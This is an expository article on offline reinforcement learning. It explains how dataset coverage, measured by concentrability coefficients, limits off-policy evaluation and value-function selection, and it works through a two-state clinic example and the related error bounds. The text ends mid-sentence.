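# How dataset coverage limits offline evaluation and model selection in reinforcement learning

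## What are off-policy evaluation and value-function selection, and why do they depend on the data?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision policy would perform, using only data that other policies produced. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each action affects both the immediate reward and the situation in which the next decision is made. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new treatment rule would perform before any patient receives it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical applications, because people are part of the environment and hard to simulate accurately, and trying out a bad policy can do harm.

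Value-function selection is the problem of choosing which OPE estimate to trust using only logged data. It arises because different OPE methods, or one method with different settings, return different estimates for the same policy.

### A patient, two states and two actions

Suppose a patient is in one of two states, sick or recovered, and each week a doctor takes one of two actions, treating or waiting. Treatment cures a sick patient with probability 0.75. Waiting leaves a sick patient sick, and a recovered patient stays recovered whatever the doctor does. Each week earns a reward of 1 if the patient is recovered and 0 if the patient is sick. These rules form a Markov decision process, meaning that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.8, makes a reward next week worth 0.8 times the same reward now.

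A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The target policy $\pi$, the one to evaluate, always treats the sick and leaves the recovered alone. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where every patient starts out sick. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For a recovered patient it is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which sums to 5. Treating a sick patient earns nothing this week, then leads to the recovered state three times in four and back to the start otherwise. Its value $x$ therefore satisfies $x = 0.8\,(0.75 \times 5 + 0.25x)$, so $x = 3.75$, and that is also $J(\pi)$. Waiting a week before following the policy is worth 0.8 × 3.75 = 3.

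The equation for $x$ is one case of the Bellman equation, which holds at every state-action pair:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\right].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ averages over the actions that $\pi$ would take there. Replacing $Q^\pi$ on the right-hand side with an arbitrary function $f$ gives $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, where $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ is the Bellman operator. The true Q-function is the only function the operator leaves unchanged, so for any other $f$ the Bellman error, $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$, is non-zero somewhere.

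The occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the target policy visits each state-action pair, with later weeks discounted: $d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to one. The data distribution $\mu(s,a)$ measures how often each pair appears in the records. For example, a clinic might have logged 1,000 patient-weeks under its own rule, the behaviour policy, which treats a sick patient only one time in ten.

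| State and action | $Q^\pi$ | Occupancy $d^\pi$ | Data $\mu$ | $d^\pi/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, treat | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Sick, wait | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Recovered, wait | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Recovered, treat | 5 | 0 | 0 | not needed |

The support of a distribution is the set of pairs to which it gives non-zero probability. Both pairs that the target policy visits are in the support of $\mu$. The empty last row does not matter, because the target policy never visits that pair. Coverage is the degree to which $\mu$ contains the pairs that $\pi$ visits. Its simplest measure, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio in the last column, which is 5 here.

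Only 50 of the clinic's 1,000 records provide information about the cure rate. If the clinic had never treated a sick patient, the ratio in the first row would be infinite. Any cure rate from 0 to 1 would then fit the records equally well, and so would any return between 0 and 4. A million more records with no treated sick patients would not narrow that range.

### Three tasks

OPE in the strict sense asks for a number: an estimate of $J(\pi)$ for one policy.

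In policy selection, a team trains several candidate policies with different algorithms or settings and wants to choose the best one, or one close to it. The obvious procedure is to run OPE on each and choose the policy with the highest estimate. Tang and Wiens (2021) compare OPE estimators for this purpose in healthcare in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the worst case, selection is no easier than evaluation, even though picking the best policy requires less information than estimating the value of every candidate. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* Their proof adds an initial decision between stopping to collect a known reward $r$ and continuing with $\pi$. A reliable selection method's choice between the two shows whether $J(\pi)$ is above or below $r$. Repeating this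 with different values of $r$ narrows down $J(\pi)$, so a method that could select policies from few samples could also evaluate them from few samples. Selection can still be easier in particular cases. For example, if all candidates perform equally well, any choice is correct, even if their shared value is hard to estimate.

Value-function selection takes candidate Q-functions $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ for a fixed policy $\pi$ and returns the one whose average over starting states is closest to $J(\pi)$. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call choosing a policy the primary task and choosing an evaluator the secondary one. A selector, which is an algorithm for the secondary task, can also compare simulators, because each simulator implies a Q-function for $\pi$.

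### How the estimators work

Importance sampling reweights whole trajectories. It multiplies the total reward of each recorded trajectory by a weight, which is the product, over the trajectory's steps, of the target policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. At the clinic, a sick patient who received treatment two weeks running would get a weight of 10 × 10 = 100, and a patient whom the doctor ever left waiting while sick would get 0. The average of the weighted rewards is unbiased if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take, but its variance can be very high. Jiang and Xie describe a process with a single state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks at random and the target policy always picks the same action. Over 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the target policy at every step,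 and all the others get a weight of 0, even though a modest dataset contains enough information to evaluate either action.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) for OPE in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. FQE avoids the product of weights by using the Bellman equation. It starts from an arbitrary function, such as zero everywhere. In each round, it computes a target for every recorded transition, equal to the reward plus $\gamma$ times the current function's value at the next state, and fits a new function to those targets by regression. With unlimited data and a separate entry for each pair, the estimates in the clinic example are 1, 1.8, 2.44 and rising towards 5 for a recovered patient, and 0, 0.6, 1.2 and rising towards 3.75 for treating a sick patient. The largest error is multiplied by 0.8 each round.

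Occupancy-ratio estimation applies importance weights to state-action pairs, so it needs no product along the trajectory. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, now usually called marginalized importance sampling. Given the ratio $w = d^\pi/\mu$, the return is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w \cdot r]/(1-\gamma)$. For the table, this gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 / 0.2 = 3.75, the correct value. In practice the ratio is unknown because $d^\pi$ depends on how the environment responds to a policy that nobody has run. The methods estimate it by requiring that the discounted visits to each pair equal those that start a trajectory plus those that arrive from a previous pair.

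Model-based estimation learns the environment's transition probabilities and then evaluates the policy inside the learned model. If 35 of the clinic's 50 treated patients recovered, the estimated cure rate would be 0.70 and the estimated return about 3.68. Counting works for two states, but a continuous state, such as a set of vital signs, requires choosing a class of models.

The best-known hybrid is the doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li (2015) extended to sequential decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. It uses an approximate model to lower the variance of importance sampling while keeping the estimate unbiased.

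### Why a held-out dataset does not settle the matter

In supervised learning, you can evaluate a classifier by counting its mistakes on labelled examples it has not seen. With 1,000 held-out images, the observed error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability, regardless of the classifier or how it was trained. Model selection in the rest of machine learning relies on this error rate, which is easy to compute.

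Logged decisions have no such label. The goal is to predict the target policy's long-run return, but the records show what followed from the behaviour policy's choices. Importance sampling can score policies on held-out data, and Jiang and Xie point out that industry uses it for one-step decisions such as choosing what to show a visitor. Over many steps, its variance usually makes it useless.

A candidate Q-function can be scored by its average squared temporal-difference error on held-out transitions, but this score can rank a wrong function above the true one. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the candidate's value at a recorded pair and the reward plus discounted next value that followed, so computing it requires no other information. In the clinic example, suppose a candidate values treating a sick patient at 4 instead of 3.75 and waiting at 3.2 instead of 3, and is otherwise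 correct. On treated sick patients, the true Q-function has an average squared error of 0.1875 and the false one 0.16; elsewhere both have zero. More data will not reverse the order, because the expected squared error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the discounted next value. The false function's Bellman error of 0.2 adds 0.04, but its values for the two possible next states are closer together, which reduces the variance from 0.1875 to 0.12.

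An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error generally requires two independent next states from the same state and action. A simulator can generate both, but a patient's record contains only one following week. The alternative is to estimate $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_i$ with another regression for each candidate, but that regression must itself be tuned, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) note in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*.

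FQE requires choosing a network architecture, a learning rate and a number of rounds, and the occupancy-ratio and model-based methods have their own settings. If a team uses FQE to tune the algorithm that trains its policies, it must also tune FQE, and a second evaluator used to tune FQE would itself need tuning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Newer estimators have the same problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) presents an estimator with a parameter whose best value varies between environments, and treats choosing that value from offline data as a separate selection problem.

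The usual workaround is to run the candidate policies in the real environment and keep the settings that did best. Paine and colleagues (2020) criticise this practice in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* because it defeats the purpose of learning offline. In their own large-scale experiments, offline estimates ranked policies reliably when they chose the learning algorithm and the method for estimating Q-values carefully. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues got a much worse result on two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with one offline algorithm and compared FQE's estimates with the policies' true scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for an uninformative one, was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. The two findings are compatible, since the reliability of the rankings depends so much on how carefully the methods are chosen.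 But a hospital that has only its records cannot check its rankings against true performance, as these experimenters could.

### What the candidate functions must contain

Without a validation score, theoretical analyses rely on assumptions about $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions from which a method may choose. Realizability means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true Q-function, $Q^\pi$. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ to any function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives a function that is also in $\mathcal{F}$.

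The second condition matters for FQE because each round fits a function to targets whose average is $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, where $f$ is the previous round's result. If that average lies outside $\mathcal{F}$, the regression returns the nearest function in $\mathcal{F}$, and the error feeds into the next round. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result that FQE can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. This can happen with only two states. Suppose the first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The class consists of functions with value $\theta$ in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second, so $\theta = 0$ is correct. If the data contain both states equally often, each round of FQE multiplies $\theta$ by $6\gamma/5$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that factor is 1.08, and the estimate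 grows without limit. If the data instead match the target policy's occupancy, with a tenth in the first state and the rest in the second, the factor falls to about 0.92 and the estimate converges to zero.

Completeness would rule out the divergence, but it is an awkward assumption. Chen and Jiang (2019) stress in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that enlarging a class can only help realizability but may destroy completeness. In the clinic example, the class that contains only $Q^\pi$ is complete, because the operator maps $Q^\pi$ to itself. Adding the zero function breaks completeness, because the operator maps it to the reward function (1 for recovered patients and 0 for sick ones), which is not in the class. Adding the reward function does not help, because the operator maps it to another new function, with value 1.8 for recovered patients and 0.6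 for treating the sick. This sequence approaches $Q^\pi$ but never reaches it, so no finite number of such additions makes the class complete.

The same reasoning explains why a finite complete class must be realizable. Repeatedly applying the operator to a function in the class produces a sequence that stays in the class and converges to $Q^\pi$, and because the class is finite, the sequence must eventually reach $Q^\pi$. The class of all functions on a small table of states and actions is trivially complete, and some environments with special structure guarantee completeness for suitable classes. Outside such cases, one can rarely verify completeness in advance, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

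In value-function selection, it is reasonable to hope that one of five candidates is roughly right. Completeness is much harder to expect. It requires the Bellman operator to map each wrong candidate to another function on the list, and training five networks with five learning rates gives no reason to think it will. Jiang and Xie observe that even with good coverage and only two candidates, one of them exactly $Q^\pi$, the standard estimation methods do not apply without a further class of helper functions.

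## How is coverage measured, and how does it enter the error bound?

The standard error bound for OPE contains the concentrability coefficient under a square root. To derive the bound, Jiang and Xie first use an exact identity to write the error in the estimated return as an average of Bellman errors over the state-action pairs that the target policy visits. They then use an inequality to replace that average with one over the pairs in the data, which introduces a density ratio. Finally, they use regression theory to show that the average over the data shrinks as the number of records grows.

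### The error in the return is an average Bellman error

Let $f$ be a candidate Q-function, and let $J_f(\pi)$ be the return it implies, which is the average of $f(s,\pi)$ over starting states. For any $f$ and any $\pi$,

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\right].$$

The reason is a telescoping sum over the steps of the target policy. At step $t$, the expected Bellman error is the expected value of $f$ at the current pair, minus the expected reward, minus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $f$ at the next pair. If we multiply this error by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps, the next-pair term of each step cancels the current-pair term of the following one. This leaves the value of $f$ at the start, which is $J_f(\pi)$, minus the discounted rewards, which sum to $J(\pi)$. The division by $1-\gamma$ undoes the factor that makes the occupancies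 sum to one.

The identity holds in the clinic example. The false candidate values treating a sick patient at 4 instead of 3.75, and its only Bellman error, 0.2, is at that state-action pair. The target policy's occupancy of the pair is 0.25, so the average Bellman error is 0.05. Dividing by one minus the discount factor, which is also 0.2, gives 0.25, the error in the return.

In this identity, Bellman errors of opposite sign cancel because the average contains no square or absolute value, and a Bellman error at a pair that the target policy never visits has no effect on the estimate. However, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ can greatly amplify Bellman errors. A Bellman error of 0.2 at every visited pair produces an error in the return of 1 when $\gamma$ is 0.8 and 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

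### The density ratio converts one average into another

The records show nothing directly about averages under $d^\pi$. They come from $\mu$, and regression on them controls squared errors averaged under $\mu$. For any function $\xi$ of states and actions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\xi^2] \;\le\; C\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\xi^2], \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The proof consists of writing $d^\pi$ as $\mu$ times the ratio $d^\pi/\mu$, then replacing the ratio at every pair with its maximum. The ratio is defined as zero where both distributions are zero, so such pairs don't affect the maximum, and as infinity where only $\mu$ is zero.

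For the false candidate, the squared Bellman error averages 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 under the clinic's data and 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 under the target policy. The ratio of the two averages is 5, the full concentrability coefficient, because the error occurs only in the state-action pair that the data cover worst. If the same error of 0.2 occurred only in waiting with a recovered patient, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.03. Their ratio would be 1.5, so the coefficient of 5 would overstate how much the average error increases under the target policy.

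This inequality also bounds the plain average in the identity, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the root mean square. For the false candidate, this step loosens the bound by a factor of two, since its average Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is 0.05 and its root mean square is 0.1.

### What regression contributes, and where it needs completeness

It remains to find a function whose squared Bellman error is small on the data. As the clinic example showed, the squared temporal-difference error cannot serve as the score, because it adds a variance that differs from candidate to candidate. A method called Bellman residual minimization estimates that variance with a second regression and subtracts it. Let $\hat{L}(g; f)$ be the average over the records of $(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2$, the error that $g$ makes in predicting the targets built from $f$. The corrected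 score is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) = \hat{L}(f; f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(g; f).$$

The best predictor of those targets is $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, and its error equals the unwanted variance. The subtraction therefore works if $\mathcal{F}$ contains $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, a condition called Bellman completeness.

Otherwise the correction can fail, as it does when the class contains only $Q^\pi$ and the false candidate. With unlimited clinic data, the false candidate predicts its own targets with an average squared error of 0.008. The true Q-function's error on those targets is about 0.024, mostly from the much more common patients who wait. The minimum is therefore 0.008, and subtracting it gives the false candidate a corrected score of zero. The true Q-function also scores zero, so the method cannot tell them apart. If the second regression may also use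 $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, which puts the value of treating the sick at 3.8, the minimum falls to 0.006. The false candidate's score then rises to 0.002, its correct squared Bellman error, and the method selects the true Q-function.

Under completeness, the function $\hat{f}$ with the lowest score satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(\hat{f} - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat{f})^2]} \;\lesssim\; V_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

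In this expression $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the class, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, which is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. For infinite classes, a measure of their complexity takes the place of $|\mathcal{F}|$. The whole argument now fits in a few lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
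|J_{\hat{f}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| &= \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat{f} - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat{f}]\right| \\
&\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(\hat{f} - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat{f})^2]} \\
&\le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\hat{f} - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat{f})^2]} \\
&\lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.
\end{aligned}$$

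Only the last line uses completeness. The lines above it hold for every function, so under coverage, any function with a small Bellman error on the data gives an accurate estimate of the return. Completeness makes it possible to find such a function.

According to the bound, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C$. If the clinic's doctors had treated one sick patient in a hundred instead of one in ten, and the two states had remained equally common, $C$ would be 50 instead of 5, and the bound would require ten times as many records. The required number depends more steeply on the discount factor. Since $V_{\max}$ contains its own factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, moving from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies the number by 10,000.

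Importance sampling has a similar bound with $C_{\mathcal{A}}^H$ in place of $C$, where $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a single action and $H$ is the number of steps. At the clinic, $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ is 10, so over 20 weeks the coefficient is $10^{20}$. Value-based methods avoid this exponential growth because they need data only on the state-action pairs that the target policy visits, whereas importance sampling needs data on the policy's whole trajectories.

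For FQE the argument is nearly the same, except that each round's function satisfies the Bellman equation only relative to the previous round's. Jiang and Xie note that the data must then cover the target policy's distribution at each time step separately, not just the discounted average over all steps, which can be more demanding. In the first week all the clinic's patients are sick and the target policy treats them all, so that week's ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, compared with 5 for the discounted occupancy.

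### Four coefficients

The maximum ratio is a crude measure, since a single badly covered pair determines it. The literature has replaced it with finer ones. With $b_f$ as shorthand for the Bellman error $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$, the four coefficients are:

$$C_\infty = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi}{\mu}, \qquad C_2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right],$$

$$C_{\mathrm{sq}} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[b_f^2]}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{avg}} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f])^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[b_f^2]}.$$

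Any of them can stand in for $C$ in the bound. The second moment $C_2$ needs only the occupancies and the data distribution, so it is easy to compute for the clinic:

| State and action | $d^\pi$ | $\mu$ | $d^\pi/\mu$ | $(d^\pi)^2/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, treat | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Sick, wait | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered, wait | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Recovered, treat | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
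| Coefficient | | | maximum: 5 | sum: 2.375 |

The second moment equals the average of the ratio over the target policy's visits, which here is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.375. It is therefore never larger than the maximum ratio, and it is much smaller when the target policy seldom visits the badly covered pairs. A pair with occupancy 0.001 and data frequency 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so $C_\infty$ is at least 100, but the pair adds only 0.1 to $C_2$.

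*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) introduced the second moment to this literature. The paper illustrates the gain with a walk along a chain of $N$ states, where the data are uniform and the policy drifts towards one end. As the policy settles there, the maximum ratio tends to $N$ and the root of the second moment tends to $\sqrt{N}$. This comparison overstates the gain, because the second moment without the root also tends to $N$. In a bound that already takes the square root of the coefficient, the two measures therefore end up equal for this policy. The second moment improves such a bound only when the ratio varies over the state-action pairs that the policy visits.

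The coefficients $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ also depend on the function class, because the proof only has to convert the Bellman errors that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can have. If every function in the class with a large Bellman error at a poorly covered pair also has a large one at well-covered pairs, the poor coverage does little harm. $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ also squares the average error in its numerator instead of averaging the squared errors, so positive and negative errors cancel as they do in the identity.

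For a class consisting of $Q^\pi$ and the clinic's false candidate, whose return is off by 0.25, the coefficients lead to these limits on its error:

| Coefficient | Value | Limit on the error in the return |
|---|---|---|
| $C_\infty$, maximum ratio | 5 | 0.50 |
| $C_2$, second moment of the ratio | 2.375 | 0.34 |
| $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$, squared Bellman errors | 5 | 0.50 |
| $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$, average Bellman error | 1.25 | 0.25 |

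Each limit is the square root of the coefficient times 0.002, divided by 0.2. $C_\infty$ is always the largest coefficient and $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ always the smallest, but $C_2$ and $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ have no fixed order. In large problems with a structured class, $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ can be far smaller than any density-based coefficient. In this example, the class does not reduce $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ because the only possible Bellman error falls on the worst-covered pair.

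The tightest coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$, gives a weaker guarantee than the others. Under $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$, Bellman residual minimization estimates the return accurately, but the estimated Q-function may be too high for some patients and too low for others. An accurate Q-function across a distribution of patients requires coverage in the sense of $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ for trajectories that start from that distribution.

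### Linear features: an infinite ratio with finite coverage

Suppose each patient receives one dose of a drug and the doctor records one outcome. There are no later decisions, so $\gamma$ is zero. Half the patients in the data received dose 1 and half received dose 3, but the target policy gives everyone dose 2. No patient in the data received dose 2, so both density coefficients are infinite.

If the expected outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, the records are nevertheless enough. The doses 1 and 3 determine the line, and the line gives the outcome at dose 2. In the notation of linear methods, each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi$, in this case $(1, \text{dose})$, and the class contains all functions of the form $\phi^\top\theta$. The matrix $\Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ records how strongly the data vary in each direction. The linear form of $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$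 is

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}} = \bar{\phi}^\top\, \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\, \bar{\phi}, \qquad \bar{\phi} = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

For a target dose $x$, this works out to $1 + (x-2)^2$. The coefficient is 1 at dose 2, the same as if the data had come from the target policy, and 17 at dose 6, where the estimate relies on extrapolation. It would be infinite if every patient in the data had received dose 1 and the target policy gave any other dose, because data from a single dose cannot determine a slope.

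*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ as the tightest known coverage parameter for estimating a return. It requires the data to cover only one direction, the target policy's average feature vector. For a one-decision problem such as the dosing example, the resulting bound does not depend on the number of features, unlike bounds that must hold for all directions at once.

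The linear form of $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ asks for more, because it takes the worst case over all directions in which the target policy's features vary:

$$\max_u \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top \Sigma_\mu u}, \qquad \Sigma_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top].$$

A policy that gives dose 0 or dose 4 with equal probability has the same average feature vector as constant dose 2, so $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is still 1, but the squared version is 4. An error in the slope shifts the predictions at doses 0 and 4 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it cancels in the average outcome but not in the average squared error.

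A cruder measure, one over the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\mu$, does not depend on the target policy and is large whenever the data cover some feature direction poorly. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, it equals one over the smallest data frequency. For the clinic it is infinite because the records contain no treated recovered patients, even though the target policy never treats recovered patients. Since the frequencies sum to one, this measure is always at least the number of state-action pairs, whereas $C_\infty$ can be smaller.

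All of this depends on the assumed form of the function. If the drug were toxic only at dose 2, the records would not show it, and $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ would still be 1. With several decisions in a row, the linear formulas also need Bellman completeness, because the Bellman errors are linear in the features only if it holds. Completeness is guaranteed in environments where the rewards and the probability of each next state are linear in known features. Amortila and colleagues observe that most research on coverage relies on completeness. They avoid this assumption for LSTDQ, which finds a linear Q-function by solving one system of equations, by measuring feature-dynamics coverage. This measure is related to aggregated concentrability, which applies when a method merges similar states.

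### Coverage of one policy and coverage of every candidate

Evaluating one policy requires coverage of that policy alone, but choosing among the policies in a set $\Pi$ by their estimated returns requires coverage of all of them. Jiang and Xie's guarantee for this procedure replaces $C$ with the largest coefficient of any policy in $\Pi$, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ with $|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|$. The number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, but the worst-covered candidate sets the coverage term. That candidate matters because a poor policy with few relevant records can be selected when its return is overestimated by chance, even if the data cover a better candidate well.

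Algorithms that learn a policy have the same difficulty. Fitted Q-iteration is the counterpart of FQE for finding the best policy: it estimates the optimal Q-function by repeated regression and outputs the policy $\pi_f$ that picks the highest-valued action. Its loss relative to the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_f) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[e_f] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^\star}}[e_f]}{1-\gamma}, \qquad e_f = f - \mathcal{T}f,$$

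where $\mathcal{T}$ is the Bellman operator for the best action instead of the target policy's. The data must therefore cover both the optimal policy and the one that the algorithm happens to output. Nobody knows the output in advance, so the analysis assumes coverage of every policy that could result.

The first coefficients were of this all-policy kind because they came from work on policy learning. Older theory bounded the final loss by the largest approximation error at any state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, objected that regression methods instead minimize an average squared error, and derived bounds in terms of that average. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, did the same for value iteration. A bound based on an average has to account for how far the distribution used for the average can differ from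 the distribution of states that policies reach.

The 2007 paper measures coverage with two coefficients. One compares the data distribution with the probabilities of a single transition, and the other compares it with the discounted distribution of future states. In a deterministic chain of $N$ states, the one-step coefficient equals $N$, but the discounted one can be small and independent of $N$. The one-step idea is now called pushforward concentrability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is never smaller than ordinary concentrability and can be arbitrarily many times larger.

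Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, extended the analysis to infinite state spaces and finite samples. They define $c(m)$ as the largest density ratio that any sequence of $m$ policies can produce after $m$ steps, and average it over $m$:

$$C_{\rho,\mu} = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m \ge 1} m\gamma^{m-1} c(m).$$

The weights add up to one, and the coefficient remains finite as long as $c(m)$ grows more slowly than $\gamma^{-m}$. Chen and Jiang simplified the definition to a single number that bounds the ratio for every distribution that any policy can produce at any step. Assuming completeness, they showed that the loss of fitted Q-iteration falls as $n^{-1/2}$, whereas closely related earlier analyses had obtained $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the loss takes four times as much data at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate and sixteen times as much at the $n^{-1/4}$ rate.

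Chen and Jiang also asked whether the coverage assumption is necessary. They looked for an environment in which even the best possible dataset fails, because a failure caused by omitting an important action only shows that the dataset was badly chosen. Their example is a tree in which the learner picks one of $A$ actions at each of $H$ steps, so there are $A^H$ possible final choices. The data distribution has a total probability of one, so at least one final choice has probability $A^{-H}$ or less. The policy that follows the path to that choice reaches it with certainty at the last step, so its ratio to the data distribution at that step is at least $A^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, that is more than a million. Using discounted occupancies changes the figure by a factor that is not exponential in $H$.

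Any single path is easy to evaluate, since data collected along it give that policy a coefficient of 1. The exponential growth comes from requiring one dataset to cover all the paths. For a short list of $m$ candidate policies the problem is mild, because no coefficient exceeds $m$ if each policy supplies an equal share of the records.

The coefficient in the tree is large because the problem is hard, not because the proof is loose. Suppose every path ends in a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one path where the probability is slightly higher, by $\varepsilon$. Finding the better path is the same as finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines, which takes on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ trials even for a learner that chooses its own actions. A good function class does not help. Chen and Jiang construct classes for the tree that satisfy realizability and completeness, and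 the logarithm of their size grows only in proportion to $H$ (about 14 for two actions and 20 steps), so the difficulty can only come from coverage.

Many environments are easier to cover than a tree because different policies visit the same states. Chen and Jiang give the example of a game in which the learner sees images, but a small number of hidden positions determines what happens. Some data distribution then covers all policies with a coefficient equal to the number of hidden positions times the number of actions. With 100 positions and four actions, the coefficient is 400, however many different images the game can show. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines an environment's coverability as the lowest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies, not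 on the data collected. It therefore distinguishes poor coverage that different data could fix from poor coverage that no data could fix, as in the tree. A clinic whose data has a high coefficient could fix the problem by collecting different data if its environment has low coverability.

Historical records rarely provide good all-policy coverage, even where it is possible, because doctors and companies do not try every option. Later work therefore aims to require only single-policy coverage, which means that the data cover one good policy, such as the optimal one. Pessimistic algorithms, which prefer policies whose estimated return is high even under unfavourable assumptions, can work with this weaker coverage, but they still tend to require completeness or something similar. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues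 (2022) found that earlier methods had relaxed either the assumption about the data or the one about the function class, but never both. Their algorithm needs coverage of only one near-optimal policy and does not need completeness, but it requires a second function class that contains the density ratio between that policy's occupancy and the data.

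## How does mixing target-policy data with other data change the error?

A dataset is certain to cover the target policy if that policy collected part of it. For example, a company might use a new recommendation rule for 4% of its visitors and keep the old rule for the rest. The target share, $\lambda$, is the fraction of records that the target policy collected. If $\nu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the remaining records, the data distribution is

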